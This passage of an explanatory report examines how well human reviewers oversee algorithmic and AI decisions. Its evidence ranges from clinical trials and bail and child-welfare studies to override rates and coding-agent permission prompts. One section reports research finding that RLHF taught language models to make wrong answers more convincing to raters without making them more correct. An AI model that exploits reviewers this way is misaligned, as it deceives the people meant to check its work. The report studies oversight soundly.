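In a trial that Sánchez reviews, fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians left much of its potential help unused, but the trial did not record why. They may have asked it the wrong questions, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions.

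*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and algorithm aversion. In signal detection terms, either warning mainly affects how readily a reviewer rejects suggestions. A radiologist who has just read about automation bias may reject more suggestions, including more correct ones.

### Comparing the pair with the model alone

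Results from single experiments can conflict, so *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The same researchers then built a system of AI agents that finds new papers, extracts the results and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's findings for generative AI, based on 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set.

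Both analyses use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

| Analysis | Combination compared with people alone | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, mostly older kinds of AI | +0.64 | −0.23 |
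| 2026, generative AI | +0.53 | −0.35 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination scored worse on the measured result than the stronger of the two alone. The first comparison, like the trial by Grimon and Mills, measures what AI adds to people, not what a reviewer adds to a model.

The average also combines opposite results. In the 2024 analysis, the pair beat both the person and the AI working alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss produced both results with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

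| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, the AI got 27% of the answers wrong, and participants using it were 17 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. They must therefore have corrected at least 63% of its errors, and more if they also overturned any of its correct answers. In the hotel review task, participants would have been more accurate if they had approved every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, human review works best where an institution least needs a model, and it will reduce accuracy in more settings as models become more accurate than their reviewers.

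That forecast assumes reviewers will keep doing what they did in the experiments. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results where the two divided the work, but it compared different experiments, so other differences between them may explain the result.

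The averages also warrant caution. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis include a score for the AI alone. The AI agents that extracted the data can make mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Picking the better performer after seeing the scores favours whichever was lucky, which makes the standard slightly too high when the two are close. The results also vary greatly between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office.

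### Reviewers whose approval trains the model

Some people who review model output label texts or rate answers rather than make decisions about individual patients or claimants. Developers use their work to train and test models, so an error they approve can affect more than one case.

To save time, developers show annotators labels suggested by a language model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment on this practice in which 410 crowdworkers labelled texts whose meaning was open to interpretation. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but they did make them more confident. The workers also adopted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull towards an answer that a person has already seen. Specialists may resist it better than crowdworkers, but the experiment did not test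 this.

In the experiment, language models also scored higher when the researchers graded them against labels that workers had produced with a model's help. The scores rose even though the models had not improved, because the workers' labels had shifted towards the models' answers.

An example shows how this happens. A model labels 1,000 texts and gets 100 wrong. Annotators review its labels, correct 40 of the errors and approve the other 60, without spoiling any correct labels. The developer stores all 1,000 as human-approved. Measured against this answer key, the model disagrees with "the humans" on only 40 texts, so its accuracy appears to be 96% when it is really 90%. In general:

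apparent accuracy = 1 − e × catch rate − (1 − e) × false override rate

Here e is the model's true error rate. If annotators approve everything, both rates are zero and any model appears perfect. A new model that labelled every text correctly would disagree with the 60 approved errors and score 94%, so the developer would conclude that it was worse than the old one.

Suppose the developer then trains the next model on the approved labels. The new model learns the 60 errors too and repeats them on similar texts, perhaps more confidently. The next annotator has even less reason to question a wrong suggestion, because the model has a recorded accuracy of 96% and the suggestion matches earlier human-approved labels. The old model, the annotator, the new model and the test now all agree on the error, and their agreement seems independent even though it all comes from one wrong suggestion that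 somebody accepted.

The obvious protection against deference is to collect some judgments before anyone sees the model's answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that classifies what texts in several languages reveal about their speakers, showed annotators the model's labels only after they had made their own. The comparison helped check the annotators as well as the model, since the model sometimes found examples that people had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that something did not look vegetarian.

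Ratings of whole answers create a stronger version of the loop, because developers train the model to win approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. This training rewards any kind of mistake that raters consistently miss.

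*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tests whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. Raters had a few minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. Ordinary RLHF, with no intent to train deception, made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. Raters' approval of wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

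The researchers then rewarded a model only when its answer was correct, which for a program meant passing every test. Correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, this training did not improve the explanations, so the raters found them unconvincing and often said they were unsure. This supports the idea that imperfect rewards had taught the earlier models to exploit raters' weaknesses. It also means that a developer who compared the two methods by approval alone could easily choose the one that produced more mistakes.

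When the override rate at a review gate falls, the model may be making fewer errors, or developers may have trained it on earlier reviewers' approvals, leaving mainly the errors that reviewers find persuasive. Program tests and later outcomes can distinguish between these explanations because they do not depend on what a reviewer found convincing.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Participants lose at most a few francs for a wrong answer. Some professionals with real patients surely take more care, but higher stakes can also encourage deference. Sánchez describes the legal position of a doctor who could face a claim for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. A doctor who thinks the second kind of claim would be harder to defend may approve a recommendation against her own judgment. Experiments without these stakes could therefore overstate or understate deference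 at work.

Participants also tend to know too little about the cases they judge. Sele and Chugunova's monitors were in Switzerland, predicting the scores of American students they had never met from school records. A social worker may know that two addresses on a file are the same building, or that a certain school reports every bruise, and such knowledge might justify an override. Giving every participant the same short profile makes the comparison fair but removes this knowledge, which may be why participants appear to have little to contribute. Lee and colleagues later found that admissions officers responded little to the displayed score, and they observe that algorithms often have smaller effects in real institutions than one would expect from the models alone.

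Even the best experiments on published lists used models that are now old. GPT-4, which scored higher than physicians but didn't help them when they used it, is several generations behind current systems. A better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot, as with the stricter face-matching settings. The laboratory results on anchoring and approval suggest that this effect could be serious, but they don't measure its size for today's models.

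The largest omission from these experiments may be long practice, since a session ends before boredom has properly set in. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, saw some sign of it when they gave participants in design workshops 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A professional might do that work for years. She could learn to recognise the model's typical mistakes at a glance, but she could also stop reading the answers or lose the skill needed to grade them herself.

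## Experiments inside working institutions

Researchers can also study reviewers at their real jobs, where they have years of practice and a full case file, and make decisions that will change people's lives. But researchers rarely know the right answer to a real case, and they can't ethically plant bad advice about a real defendant or child. Several teams have worked around these limits by using a random draw, a software fault or a change in the law. In most of their studies, professionals gave the model's score less weight than many laboratory participants gave to planted advice. It is much harder to establish that this improved their decisions.

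### Two scores for one applicant

The most direct measurement comes from a highly selective American university. In the 2021–22 admissions cycle, standardised test scores were optional and more people applied, so officers had more files to read and less information for comparing them. The university introduced a model, based on its own past decisions, that predicted each applicant's chance of admission. Officers saw the prediction beside the application as a number from 1 to 10. They could use it to decide which files to read first, but no score led to automatic admission or rejection. They also read recommendation letters, which the model did not have.

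Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether the score that officers saw affected an applicant's chances of admission. Because deliberately lowering some applicants' scores would have been unethical, they built two models of similar accuracy that often disagreed about individuals. Both models used the same method, but one learned from one year of decisions and the other from two. In a test on earlier applications, one model ranked a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one 87% of the time, and the other 88%.

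A random draw then determined which model's score officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. Officers did not know which model a score came from. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, and those scores differed by two points on average.

For an applicant with two different scores, let H be the higher and L the lower. Let Y(H) be 1 if the university would admit the applicant after officers saw H, and 0 if it would not, and define Y(L) in the same way. Then:

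algorithmic sensitivity = average of [Y(H) − Y(L)]

If a university would admit 40% of a group when officers saw their higher scores and 30% when they saw their lower ones, its sensitivity for that group would be ten percentage points. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, because officers see only one of the scores. But that score was chosen at random, so among applicants whom the first model scored higher, those shown with their higher score and those shown with their lower score should otherwise be alike, and their admission rates can be compared. The same is true of applicants whom the second model scored higher. The overall estimate is the weighted average of the differences in admission rates for these two groups.

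| Applicants | Number | Admission rate, higher score shown | Admission rate, lower score shown | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model scored them higher | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 |
| Second model scored them higher | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 |
| Both groups | 14,305 | 4.38% | 3.96% | 0.42 |

The overall estimate has a standard error of 0.33 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size even if the scores had no effect.

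Admission rates nevertheless rose steadily with the displayed score. The experiment suggests that the officers mostly agreed with the model because it had learned from the university's earlier decisions and they were still judging applicants in much the same way. The rise in admission rates alone therefore does not show that they were following the model.

### What the admissions result leaves open

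The university admitted only 5.44% of applicants, so even an effect that matters to applicants would look small in percentage points. Among applicants with two different scores, the estimated effect of 0.42 points would raise the chance of admission by about a tenth, and the top of the confidence interval would raise it by more than a quarter. If officers had seen the higher score instead of the lower one for all 14,305 of these applicants, the estimate implies about 60 more admissions, and the top of the interval about 150, compared with about 1,060 admissions in all. The experiment rules out heavy dependence on the score, but not an effect that an applicant would care about.

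If officers followed the score, a five-point gap between the models' scores should also affect admission more than a one-point gap. The results don't show this pattern, but the published breakdown subtracts the admission rates in the wrong order for applicants whom the first model scored higher, so a benefit from the higher score appears as a penalty. With the order corrected, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 2.4 percentage points where the scores differed by three points and lowered it by 4.3 percentage points where they differed by five. The second figure is based on only 12 admitted applicants. These differences are probably noise, since officers would have no reason to respond favorably to a three-point advantage but unfavorably to a larger one.

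Lee and colleagues also looked separately at applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model, since these were more likely to be admitted. They report an average effect of −0.5 points, but the admission rates they list imply +0.5. Chance could easily produce either figure.

A sensitivity near zero could mean that officers ignored the score, or that they used it as a rough guide and saw no real difference between a 5 and a 7. Officers who used it as a rough guide might still have reacted strongly to a 1 where the other model would have given a 9, but the two models almost never disagreed that much. Some officers may also have trusted high scores while others reacted against them, and these effects could have offset each other in the average.

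The experiment also could not detect a fault that the two models shared. If the university had undervalued applicants from poor schools in the past, both models would probably have learned to do the same, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Lee and colleagues therefore warn that their result does not show that officers were providing the oversight policymakers expect.

### A judge with and without a score

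A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, varied whether a judge saw a risk score. At the first hearing after an arrest, the judge decides whether the accused can go free by signing a promise to return to court, called a signature bond, or must deposit cash. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

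From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the judge a printout of the assessment if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not arrange for a particular case to get a printout. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year.

| | Without the score | With the score |
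|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Smaller cash bond | 132 (14.0%) | 130 (13.7%) |
| Larger cash bond | 106 (11.2%) | 113 (11.9%) |
| Missed court | 276 (29.3%) | 282 (29.7%) |
| Committed a new crime | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |

The totals were nearly identical, but the score may have shifted decisions about women and men in opposite directions. The share of women who received a signature bond was 79% without the score and 84% with it, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. Imai and colleagues describe the evidence for a gender difference as only suggestive, and the trial included 400 women. If the difference is real, the score widened an existing gap between men and women even though it does not use gender. The researchers found little effect on racial differences.

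These figures don't show that the judge ignored the printout, because a score that confirmed what the judge already thought would not have changed the decision. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the accused's job and family.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the same trial, found that the recommendation tended to be harsher than the judge when the two disagreed. Imai and colleagues calculate that the recommendations may be too severe unless a community considers missed hearings and new crimes much worse than needless cash bail. Someone who gives great weight to preventing crime could conclude instead that the judge was too lenient.

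### Wrong scores at the hotline

A software fault at Allegheny County's hotline showed call workers wrong scores, which researchers could not ethically have done on purpose. The workers partly corrected for the errors, but did so much better when scores were too low than when they were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that among families whose correct score would have made an investigation the default, the share investigated was about the same whatever score the workers saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. When the score was too high, workers were noticeably more sceptical only at the top of the scale.

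This imbalance may reflect a sensible fear of leaving a child in danger. The cause may also be simpler: the false zeros hid history that the county's records still showed, so a worker only had to take the records seriously, even without noticing any fault. The tool displayed a number without the facts behind it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether adding those facts would have helped. Workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

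The fault could affect only families that had a history to erase, so the families with understated scores were not a random sample and probably differed from others with the same displayed score. The results are good evidence that workers used the records, but much weaker evidence about whether workers would catch an error that was also in the records, or one that came from the model's reasoning.

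### When the score comes with a default

Kentucky's bail decisions offer a rare chance to separate the effect of a prediction from that of a recommendation. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer phones a judge and describes the case, and the judge sets bail within minutes. In 2011 the officer could also report a risk level based on a checklist. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a previous felony conviction added one. A total of up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high.

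In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The risk checklist stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk." Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the change raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by 15 percentage points, from about 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

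The law also required officers to mention the risk level in every call, so part of the rise could have come from judges who had not heard it before. Albright estimates that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other cases, she finds that adding a default recommendation to the same prediction made release without money bail 30–40% more likely for defendants near the high-risk threshold.

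Albright thinks the reason is blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is public. If the judge jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody can ever prove it. In a simplified form of her model, a judge requires money bail when:

chance of misconduct × cost of being blamed > chance of being jailed for lack of money × cost of jailing

Suppose 60% of defendants would stay in jail if the judge required money, and being blamed for misconduct is five times as bad for the judge as jailing someone. The judge will then require money whenever the chance of misconduct is above 12%. If the judge can say that the law recommended release, the legislature takes some of the blame. If that makes being blamed half as bad for the judge, the threshold rises to 24%, even though the judge's view of each defendant hasn't changed. Mambila clients who say they were only following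 the oracle's orders get similar protection.

The legislature could have set the cutoff almost anywhere on the same checklist. The cutoff it chose covered 90% of cases, though judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. A cutoff matching that practice would have been 4 points instead of 14. Legislators thus exercised a great deal of discretion before any judge applied the cutoff.

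Judges still often rejected the default. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed it, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%. This rise is smaller than Albright's 15 points partly because it measures something different. Some defendants whom judges now released without money bail would previously have paid bail and gone home anyway. Those who cannot pay may stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail before trial because he could not pay $7,500.

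The overrides affected white and Black defendants unequally. An earlier version of the study, Albright (2024), found that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had released low- and moderate-risk defendants of both groups at similar rates. Afterwards, the white defendants were about ten percentage points more likely than the Black defendants to benefit.

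Most of the racial difference in Albright's 2024 analysis arose because judges who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less for everybody. The difference shrank by 75% and lost statistical significance once Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently. These results are therefore stronger evidence of unequal treatment across the state than of unequal treatment by the same judge. Some judges may also have made harsher exceptions for Black defendants, and De-Arteaga and colleagues report that Albright's 2019 paper found evidence of this.

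### Overrides that widen a gap and overrides that narrow it

At the Allegheny County hotline, discretion seemed to have the opposite effect. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that if the tool alone had chosen which children to investigate, the investigation rate would have been 20 points higher for Black children than for white children. Under the workers' actual decisions, it was nine points higher. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) then repeated the work with better data from the county. The table compares their new figures with Albright's. In both places, the gap disadvantages Black people.

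| Decision | Racial gap if staff had always followed the tool | Actual racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating a reported child, Allegheny County | 17.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Release without money bail, Kentucky | 3.3 points | 9.3 points |

Forbidding overrides would have widened racial gaps in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and narrowed them in Kentucky. Knowing that reviewers override a model is therefore not enough to tell whether their overrides widen or narrow these gaps.

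The Allegheny result is also a smaller achievement than it first appears. The gap was already 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool, and the county never let the tool decide alone, so the workers largely kept the existing gap and avoided a larger one.

A smaller gap does not prove that decisions were fairer, either. Choosing children by lottery would have removed the gap but left many children in danger. To judge fairness, we would also need to know which children in each group needed help.

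The accuracy figures don't settle that. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers using it for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which was more accurate. Both comparisons also measure the workers' accuracy against the outcomes the tool was built to predict, which the workers were not trying to predict. An investigation can lead to a child's removal, so the decision to investigate can affect the outcome used to evaluate it.

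### Judges who wanted something else

Virginia's judges disagreed with their risk scores in a more specific way. In the early 2000s, the state added the scores to its sentencing guidelines for two groups of offenders. For nonviolent offenders, a low score led to a recommendation against jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the upper end of the recommended sentencing range. Judges still decided the sentence.

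*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares offenders whose scores were just above or below a cutoff. These offenders are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their sentences probably comes from the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who narrowly qualified for the lenient recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders who narrowly crossed into the higher range were six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were 34% longer.

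The scores clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for an alternative to jail or prison received one. Judges' departures from the recommendations favored young offenders. Youth adds a lot to a risk score because young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. The score's introduction raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by four points relative to older offenders. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points. The judges may have known that these offenders were risky and still thought they deserved less punishment.

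The judges' discretion also had drawbacks. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate from simulations that if judges had strictly followed the score, fewer people would have gone to jail or prison, but young offenders would have received longer sentences. Whether the judges' overrides were an improvement therefore depends partly on how much leniency towards the young is worth, which no prediction model can calculate.

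The 2019 paper found no evidence of a statewide change in racial disparities, though it could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges there still used their discretion unequally, giving white defendants with high scores more lenient sentences than Black defendants with the same scores.

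### Why professionals resisted more

Working conditions probably explain the difference between these professionals and laboratory participants better than expertise does. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Most of these professionals had evidence besides the score, such as the hotline call, a police officer's account or a recommendation letter, whereas Sele and Chugunova's monitors had no such evidence.

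The professionals also already had a way of making decisions when the score was introduced, so they could treat it as one more piece of information. The hotline workers had learned the job without it, and Virginia's judges were already lenient towards young defendants.

The score's official role also mattered. At the university, the score was a rough guide to which files deserved attention, so an officer could disagree with it without overruling anyone. Kentucky's law and Virginia's guidelines attached recommended decisions to their scores, and those recommendations influenced judges' decisions, though judges departed from many of them.

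This last explanation has the best support, because Albright could compare the same kind of prediction with and without a default. None of these studies varied how much other evidence reviewers had or how long they had worked without a score. Lee and colleagues say they cannot identify which features of the admissions office kept the score's influence small.

The contrast with the laboratory is also flawed, because the laboratory experiments planted clear errors, while the admissions and Dane County trials averaged over ordinary cases in which the score was usually reasonable. An officer who barely reacts to the difference between a 5 and a 7 might still accept an absurd score, and those trials would not show it. The hotline fault is the closest parallel to planted errors, but in that case the correct information was in another database.

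### Resisting a score and improving on it

A reviewer who departs from a model's score has shown discretion. To show that her discretion improved results, researchers need to define a good result and compare the results of her decisions with those the score alone would have produced.

The child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills comes closer to this than most, because it measured harm to children. Hundreds of social workers could consult a score, and they did so in at least 73% of decisions. They were free to ignore it, and it used only records they could already open. The trial found a fall in injuries overall, and access to the score also roughly halved the differences in harm between children of different races, sexes and income groups. Workers could benefit from the score without following it, perhaps because it summarised in seconds a history they had only minutes to read.

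Neither Grimon and Mills nor the Dane County researchers had a group in which the score alone decided each case. Few courts would allow one, so researchers have to use the cases they have to estimate what would have happened without human review.

A newer trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Utah makes that estimate easier to defend. *Triage Score* (2026) uses its data to compare judges alone, judges with the assessment and the assessment alone. The researchers recorded all the information available to judges at the time of each decision. This lets them compare defendants who looked alike on paper but whom judges treated differently, and use the outcomes of those released to estimate what the others would have done if released. The method fails if judges reacted to something that was not recorded, such as a defendant's manner in court. Someone must also decide how many needless days in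 jail are as bad as one new crime, and a judge and a legislature may disagree.

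## Decision records and what override rates can show

Most institutions never run a trial of their reviewers, but many log the model's outputs and the reviewers' decisions. They usually publish only the share of outputs that reviewers left unchanged, which in several well-known cases is about 95% or more. Careful reviewers of a good model would produce the same figure, so it doesn't prove that nobody is really reviewing, as critics often claim. Interpreting it requires at least a rough idea of how often the model is wrong.

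### Profiles in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. Profile II gave access to the widest range of help, including training and subsidised work, and carried obligations backed by sanctions. People in profile III had no right to any regular programme. The software scored the answers to 24 questions, 16 of which a caseworker filled in during an interview. It then proposed a profile, and the caseworker made the final choice. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) report in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that staff corrected fewer than 4% of profiles. In an early count, the share was 0.6%.

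Nobody can compare these rates with the software's error rate, because there was no definition of a correct profile. The law asked only for help that was "appropriate" to a person's needs. Internal documents show that the labour ministry tried out versions of the formula until it split the unemployed 20–60–20 between the profiles. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, the ministry did no statistical analysis to match profiles to needs and did not try to estimate anyone's chances of finding work. The actual split also missed the ministry's target at one point, when it was 2%, 65% and 33% according to Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*.

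The ministry later changed the target to 15–70–15, and expected this to affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed before any caseworker opened their files. That is more than twice the share of people whose profiles caseworkers corrected.

The rules also made disagreeing more work than agreeing, since caseworkers had to justify a choice only if it differed from the software's. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that staff were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they were critical of it. They attribute this reluctance partly to policy and to office conditions, including electronic surveillance and workload.

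They also found that some staff worked around the software without openly correcting it. A caseworker who wanted a particular profile could choose interview answers that would produce it. The log would then show agreement even though she had decided the result herself. The Polish rate therefore probably mixes real agreement, reluctance to write a justification and hidden overrides, and the log can't separate them.

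In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, should have listed the data used for profiling. A new government withdrew the system the following year. The ruling concerned data protection procedure, so it did not settle whether the caseworkers' review was adequate.

### Risk scores for domestic violence in Spain

Spanish police use a program called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner. An officer asks her a series of questions, and the software produces a risk level that determines her protection, which ranges from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. Officers can raise the level by hand. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, a 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

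The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) later attributed the same figure to officials, and Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* also gives it. These accounts may be repeating a ten-year-old result rather than reporting separate measurements. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, concludes that the decision "is being left to an algorithm".

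The rate alone can't establish that, but it does limit how many errors the officers could have caught. Even if every override corrects a mistake, reviewers can't catch more mistakes than they make overrides:

highest possible catch rate = override rate / error rate

The Star reports that about 14% of women whom the software rated as low risk later reported new harm, as did 8% of those it rated as negligible risk. Suppose the software rates 1,000 women as low risk, 140 of them suffer new violence, and officers raise 50 of the 1,000 ratings, or 5%. If all 50 belonged to women who suffered new violence, the officers would have caught 36% of those cases. They would have caught fewer if any of the 50 belonged to other women.

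This calculation is too strict because it treats every low rating followed by violence as an error. A low rating doesn't mean there is no risk, and if a group of women faces a 14% risk, perhaps nobody could have known which of them an abuser would attack. The count also misses new violence that women never report. And if an officer raises a rating and the added protection prevents an attack, there is no attack to show that she was right.

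The deaths are even harder to interpret. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. If 80% of all assessed women had such ratings, they would have been only about a third as likely to be killed as the others, and the software would have identified the women in greatest danger reasonably well. If only 40% had them, it would have done worse than chance. The files of those 55 women would be more useful than the count, because they could show whether the officers had evidence that should have led them to raise the ratings.

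The women might have supplied some of that evidence, since they know their abusers. But only 35% knew their risk score, according to Eticas, and a woman who doesn't know her score can't tell the officer that it looks too low. Eticas had offered the ministry a free, confidential audit from 2018 on, without result, and instead reverse-engineered the system from outside. In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the program after questions about its effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

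### Reoffending scores in Catalan prisons

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. Prison professionals make their own evaluations, which inform parole decisions, and they can disagree with the tool. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their evaluations seem to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases.

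A little arithmetic shows how much agreement to expect from people who judge independently. If a reviewer is right with probability a and the tool with probability b, and their mistakes on a yes-or-no question are unrelated, then:

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Catalan government sources told the newspaper Ara that RisCanvi's success rate is between 75% and 80%. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool, considers it comparable in accuracy to human experts. If the tool and the staff are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, they should agree in 68% of cases. Agreement far above that would mean they make many of the same mistakes, either because they rely on the same facts or because the staff adopt the tool's answer.

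Castillo Ocaranza also found that RisCanvi tends to be more lenient than the experts. If professionals who judge alone are stricter than the tool, while those who see its result nearly always match it, the result has probably influenced them. Having the same staff rate some inmates before they see the tool's result would provide better evidence.

RisCanvi's error rate depends on what counts as an error. Eticas cites a Catalan study of 410 prisoners who received temporary release in 2010. Of those whom RisCanvi had rated medium or high risk for violence, 42.7% did not reoffend. That is a high error rate if the rating meant "he will reoffend", but if it meant a risk of about 57%, the rating was accurate and a reviewer who approved it made no mistake. The study also covered only prisoners who had been let out, because the others had no opportunity to reoffend in the community.

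In 2016 RisCanvi began to distinguish between kinds of reoffence. One of the researchers behind the tool told Euronews (2024) that this had reduced false alarms. The audit firm Dribia, which had access to official data from 2015 to 2020, found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality, though the tool's scores had not reflected that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. A reviewer who knew this would have a good reason to override the scores of such inmates. RisCanvi has been central to the parole process for about 15 years, and the European Union's AI Act now classes it as high-risk.

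### Commands from a coding agent

The most informative approval figures come from software development. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes programs and runs commands on its user's computer. In manual mode it asks for permission first, so a developer may have to make dozens or hundreds of small reviews a day. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts.

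Most commands are routine, so approving most of them could be sensible. To check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a separate automated check that blocks risky actions. The table was calculated from the published totals.

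| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed. Repetition seems to have made them worse, since they rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A person who saw only the few commands that the classifier was unsure about might do better.

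The approval rate could not have revealed any of this. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those. Of the 300 prompts they would reject out of 10,000, only one or two would be dangerous. The rest would be commands they disliked for other reasons.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out commands that ran without review. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. An approval rate covers only the commands people are asked to review, so it can stay the same while more and more commands run without review.

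The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. They are evidently willing to reject a proposal when it gives them something substantial to read and their decision affects the work ahead. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands, or more a matter of taste, so the gap between the rejection rates for plans and commands does not measure attention alone.

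Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual prompts with the classifier, which became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. The testers worked in a test environment, where they would lose nothing if a folder was deleted, and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also gives no false override rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, so we can't use the accuracy formula to tell which would do better overall. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

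### Testing whether decisions contain extra information

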